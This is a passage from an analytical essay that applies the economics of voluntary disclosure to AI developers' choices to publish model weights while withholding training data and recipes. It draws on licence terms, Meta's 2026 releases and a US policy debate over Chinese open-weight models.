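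## Why developers disclose some parts and keep others

If safety rarely justifies withholding a recipe once the weights are public, developers must usually have other reasons for what they publish and what they withhold, but few explain them. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when people volunteer private information, and their theory helps sort the possible reasons.

### When silence counts against a seller

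Sanford Grossman argued in 1981 that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will do so, because buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality. Milgrom (1981) made a similar argument in *Good News and Bad News*, where buyers assume that a salesman withholds only information that is bad for his product.

Suppose product quality lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and proving it costs nothing. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would value each product at the average, 0.5. Sellers with better products would then gain by proving their quality. The rest would average only 0.25, so sellers above 0.25 would disclose too, and this process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only the worst seller was silent.

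In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed how a cost of disclosure can stop it. The cost might be an auditor's fee or the harm done when competitors learn something useful. Let *c* be the cost and *P* the value that buyers place on a silent seller's product. A seller with quality *x* discloses only if *x* − *c* is at least *P*, so the silent sellers are those below *P* + *c*, and their average quality is half of that. Buyers value them correctly when

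*P* = (*P* + *c*) / 2, which gives *P* = *c*.

With a disclosure cost of 0.2, buyers value silent sellers' products at 0.2, and only sellers with quality above 0.4 disclose. A seller with quality 0.5 nets 0.3 by disclosing, which beats the 0.2 from staying silent. A seller with quality 0.35 would net only 0.15, so it stays silent even though its product is better than buyers think.

Ronald Dye found another obstacle in 1985, which applies even when disclosure is free. Some sellers don't know the quality of their own product and can't prove that they don't know. If a quarter of sellers are uninformed, those who know their quality disclose it only when it is above one-third, and buyers value the products of silent sellers at one-third. Half of the silent sellers are then uninformed, with an average quality of one-half, and the other half are hiding quality that averages one-sixth.

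In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) combine these models by giving each seller a private cost that buyers can only guess. The result is Verrecchia's model if every seller has the same cost, and Dye's if each cost is either zero or infinite. When costs vary, some sellers disclose bad news because it costs them little, while others withhold good news. They found many negative surprises in managers' earnings forecasts, which models without random costs would rule out.

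### Where the theory fits AI releases

This research is about companies and investors, but the analogy to AI developers works fairly well for benchmark scores. Any developer can run the popular tests for a tiny fraction of the cost of training, and customers know this. If a developer leaves a well-known test out of its announcement, customers may suspect that its model did badly. If the weights are open, customers can also run the test themselves, so the developer gains little by hiding a poor score.

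This may be why DeepSeek was willing to write in its V4 report that the model trails the best closed models by about three to six months. British government testers later put V4-Pro's lag on short hacking tasks at five months, so their results would probably have contradicted a much bolder claim.

The analogy is much weaker for training data. The theory assumes that sellers can prove what they disclose, but outsiders can't confirm a developer's list of sources from the weights. It also assumes that buyers care about the answer. Most users can judge a model by trying it, and by 2025 most downloads on Hugging Face were of models without disclosed training data, so developers evidently don't lose many users by withholding this information.

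A developer also has more than one audience. Customers might think better of a model that learned from excellent books, but the books' owners might sue and competitors might buy the same books. Disclosure would then do more harm than good, so developers would keep quiet whether their data was superb or poor. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that the harm depends on things a company knows better than outsiders do, including how easily others can copy its technology.

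### Bostrom's six kinds of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness involves separate choices about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. His main concern was the period when someone is close to building very advanced AI.

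A developer with a long lead could delay for safety work, or accept a safer system that performs less well, without being overtaken. Openness about science and code, and possibly about capabilities, would help competitors catch up, so any developer that slowed down might lose the race. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals looked better in both the short and the long term. Other developers can adopt a published safety technique, and people who know what a developer is trying to achieve can object before it succeeds.

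The argument depends on how a leading developer would use its lead. Openness about science helps others catch up, which could do harm if the developer would have spent the extra months on safety, but much less is lost if it would have spent them selling the product.

Bostrom's list did not include model weights. Publishing weights spreads a capability immediately but reveals only part of the science behind it, so competitors can use the model and still not know how to build the next one. DeepSeek did almost the reverse of what Bostrom's analysis favours when it released V4. It published the weights and a detailed account of the architecture, but its technical report has no section on safety.

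### What developers gain from free weights

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, objected to open weights on commercial grounds in 2025: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn’t give it away." The analyst firm RedMonk, whose clients include Amazon, quotes him to support its view that open weights are a tactic and not a business model.

One such tactic is to lower the price of a complement, something people use together with the company's product, as drivers use petrol with cars. When the complement gets cheaper, demand for the product rises. Lambert lists this among the reasons big companies support open models. NVIDIA is the clearest case, since every popular open model needs chips to run. The motive also fits NVIDIA's unusual willingness to publish data and training methods, because a customer who trains a model needs far more chips than one who only runs it.

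RedMonk gives similar explanations for several other developers. IBM can sell consulting and software to companies that rely on its Granite models, and Alibaba and Google can use their models to bring customers to their cloud services. Google and Meta can also pay for model development with advertising profits. None of these businesses requires the developer to publish its training data.

Free weights can also hurt a rival that depends on selling access to its models. According to RedMonk, Kimi K3 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 at roughly half the cost. That is good evidence of pressure on prices but not of a plan to cause it, because a new company with no reputation has to charge less anyway.

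Developers also get free engineering work. An outside engineer helped find the faults in Kimi K2's chat template, and AMD's engineers made DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times as fast on AMD chips. Both jobs required the weights and some code, but not the training data.

Evidence on recruitment is thinner. Researchers like to publish, and a laboratory that lets them may find it easier to hire. One of Lambert's reasons for building open models is that it helped his career by setting him apart when he was not yet an insider in the field. He also names scientific progress and safety. These motives are a reason to publish data and code too, and he helped build OLMo, which comes with both. One researcher's account doesn't show how much openness helps a large company hire.

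### National standing

RedMonk reports that China treats open-weight models as a way to become the leading AI power by 2030. The firm lists an $8 billion national investment fund among the sources of subsidies for companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. It also cites a report that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter's users are not typical, but such a large rise probably reflects a real change.

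State support helps explain how a company can afford to give weights away, but it doesn't show that the government chose what each company would disclose. Company practices also differ, with DeepSeek using the permissive MIT licence and Moonshot asking large hosts for money.

American developers also cite national interests. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects open models to dominate and wants the centre of their development to stay in the United States. Wang also expects developers in China to use Meta's model and welcomes that. To lead in open models, a country needs good models that people elsewhere adopt, which again requires releasing weights but not data or recipes. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Western open models get far more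 use than Chinese ones of similar size and quality, even though the Chinese models usually come out first.

Publicly funded projects in smaller countries have tended to disclose more. The Swiss developers of Apertus published their training data, and Spain's ALIA has an open pipeline. Public bodies have less to lose from helping competitors, and taxpayers can reasonably ask to see what they paid for.

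### Meta's changes of course in 2026

Meta had been the best-known American supporter of open weights, but it kept Muse Spark closed when it launched the model in April 2026. RedMonk quotes a description from the time that called the model "not suitable for open sourcing". A version of it was available for anyone to download six months later.

| Date in 2026 | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| 8 April | Launched Muse Spark as a closed model and said it hoped to open later versions |
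| August | Released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model, and promised those of Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Early September | Launched Muse Spark 1.3 without saying whether it would open the weights |
| Mid-October | Launched Muse Wonder, a stronger closed model |
| 15 October | Released the weights of Muse Spark Open |

The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) suggested that Meta had closed the model to protect its new methods while it caught up with rivals. By August, Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggested that Meta was responding to customers who wanted more control over their models and faced rising bills for running them. The two explanations are compatible, because Meta opened an older model and kept its newest ones closed.

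Muse Spark Open is based on version 1.2, which Meta had launched about ten weeks earlier, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). Lambert estimates that the open model's extra safety training lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by only one point, so Meta did not deliberately release a badly weakened model.

Wang has said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. The timing fits this policy, since Meta released Muse Spark Open only days after Muse Wonder replaced the Spark models as its best. But Meta had promised the weights in August, and two competitors, Reflection and Mistral, announced open-weight models in the same week. Lambert notes that Meta released its weights before either of them. The policy, the promise or the competition could have determined the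 exact date.

The policy is in tension with Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. Kitson contrasts this remark with Meta's own closed model.

Kitson also links the release to the EU's exemption for open-source models. The exemption was probably not a major motive, because Meta's licence forbids some uses and Muse Spark Open therefore probably doesn't qualify. The exemption also excludes models that pose systemic risk. With 42 billion active parameters, the model would exceed the threshold for that category if Meta trained it on more than about 40 trillion tokens. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, makes the general point that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models.

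### Licences that collect revenue

Three of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came with licences that require some businesses to make a separate agreement with the developer. All three licences use a $20 million threshold, but they apply it to different things.

| Model | Who needs an agreement or authorisation | Label that products must show |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to language models, if their group's total revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months | "Kimi K3", above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
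| MiniMax M3 | Companies whose products based on the model earn over $20 million a year | "Built with MiniMax M3", for any commercial use |
| Muse Spark Open | Companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have gross revenue above $20 million in 12 months | "Built with Muse Spark Open" |

The terms for Muse come from Riley. Lambert first gave the threshold as $20 million a month, but in a later lecture he grouped Muse with Kimi K3 as models with a $20 million limit for hosting services.

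Suppose a company with $500 million in revenue builds a travel app on one of these models and doesn't host models for anyone else. If the app earns $5 million a year, the company doesn't need an agreement for any of the three, though it has to notify MiniMax. If the app earns $30 million, the company needs MiniMax's permission but still not Moonshot's or Meta's.

If the company also sells access to language models, even other developers' models, the licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires it to get an agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose, including the travel app. The only exceptions are purely internal use and access through Moonshot or a certified partner.

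The blog Interconnected calls Moonshot's threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot presumably intended this. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few users to run it on their own hardware. Most will use a host, and Moonshot can ask the host for a share.

Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* cites a Reuters report that Moonshot wanted Microsoft, Amazon and Google to share up to 30 per cent of their revenue from K3. The talks were at an early stage and could still have failed. DeepSeek's MIT licence, by contrast, lets any company host V4 without paying.

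Developers have both tightened and loosened their licences from one model to the next. Moonshot only asked very large users of K2 to display the model's name (Willison, 2026), but its terms for K3 are much stricter. MiniMax barred all commercial use of M2.7 without written permission, then allowed smaller businesses to use M3 after sending a notice.

Model size also seems to affect licence terms. Meta released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but wrote stricter terms for the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache and a 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a restrictive licence. Many people can run the small models themselves, so a clause aimed at companies that host them would bring in less money.

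These licences lower the cost of disclosing weights, in Verrecchia's sense, because the developer can recover some of the hosting revenue it would otherwise lose. A licence can't do this nearly as well for a recipe, because copyright covers the wording of a technical report but not the method it describes. A competitor can read about a better training method and use it without paying. A patent could prevent this in principle, but it would be hard to prove how a rival had trained its model. Even a developer with nothing to hide therefore has a good commercial reason to publish weights and withhold recipes.

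The protection for weights is not very secure either. RedMonk notes that courts have not settled whether copyright applies to weights. Lambert expects many users to ignore Meta's licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. A large cloud company with a legal department is much less likely than a start-up to risk violating a licence, and Moonshot hopes to earn the most from customers of that kind.

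### The debate in Washington

In late July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3's release, the White House raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. The Treasury Secretary and the president's science adviser also mentioned sanctions and other penalties. This came amid accusations, which RedMonk calls unsubstantiated, that Chinese developers had distilled American models.

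The technology industry objected quickly. A trade association of small start-ups opposed a ban within two days. Two days later Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, published a letter against restrictions on open models, signed by Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Hugging Face, Mistral and others. Google and OpenAI signed the next day, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week. Anthropic was not among the first signatories or the two that joined the next day.

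Many signatories had an obvious interest. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, Hugging Face distributes the models, and start-ups build products on them. Google and OpenAI are more surprising signatories, because a ban would have removed some of their cheapest competitors. Both have released open weights of their own, however. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, would also gain from restrictions. It says its main concern is the danger of powerful models without safeguards, and the British and American tests of hacking ability give that concern some support.

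The debate mixed the question of whether anyone should publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking, wherever it comes from, with the question of whether American companies should depend on Chinese models. The proposed ban addressed only the second question, and it would not have stopped a criminal from downloading Kimi K3. It might have cut Moonshot's income from American cloud companies, which could have made publishing the next model's weights less attractive.

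Enforcement would also have depended on disclosure. If an American company fine-tuned a Chinese model and released it under a new name, regulators would have needed to find out where the weights came from. Tests for related weights can show this when both models are open, but not when the company offers the renamed model only as a service.

According to Mozilla, the US government had debated a ban by September and decided against it. However, TechCentral.ie reported on 21 October that federal agencies were no longer allowed to use DeepSeek.

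### Inferring ability and intent

An open-weight model shows the minimum its developer can do. Someone who judged Meta only by Muse Spark Open in October would have missed Muse Wonder, and when OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was weaker than the company's closed o3 model. The gap between a company's open and closed models is a business decision, so it can change quickly even when the company's abilities don't.

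A developer's intent is harder to determine. Meta's view in April that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release could have been a sincere safety judgement. The later version it opened in October had extra safety training, and by then anyone could download Chinese models that were better at coding. But a company that wanted to keep its best model to itself would have said the same thing in April.

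Developers also delay releasing weights for different reasons. In 2019 OpenAI held back the weights of GPT-2 for about nine months because it was worried about spam and offensive text. RedMonk thinks delays are now much more likely to be commercial. It finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take a hundred days or more. Z.ai attributed its two-week delay with GLM-5.3 to safety work, but that is about the usual delay for a Chinese model, so it is not evidence of unusual care.

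Dye's model helps distinguish some kinds of nondisclosure. A developer that trains a model knows which datasets, learning rate and reward rules it used. If its report omits these, it has chosen not to disclose them, although the reason may be innocent. It may have signed a contract that forbids disclosure, fear a copyright lawsuit, or lack the staff to turn internal notes into something others can use. DeepSeek gave this last reason for not releasing its inference engine.

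A developer may have no safety test results to disclose because it never ran the tests. The more common this is, the less outsiders can infer from silence. In the earlier example, buyers valued silent sellers at 0.33 when a quarter of all sellers were uninformed. If half were uninformed, the figure would rise to 0.41, not far below the average of 0.5 for all sellers. So when a developer publishes no results on hacking or biological weapons, outsiders shouldn't conclude that the results were alarming. But an untested model can be just as dangerous as one with alarming results, and users can't tell the two cases apart without testing the model themselves.

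Changes in what a developer publishes are often more informative than a single omission. A small staff or a general habit of secrecy would affect every release, so neither easily explains why a company stops disclosing something. Meta named its data sources for the first LLaMA model but not for Llama 2, which suggested it had a new reason to withhold this information well before court records showed how much the company worried about copyright.
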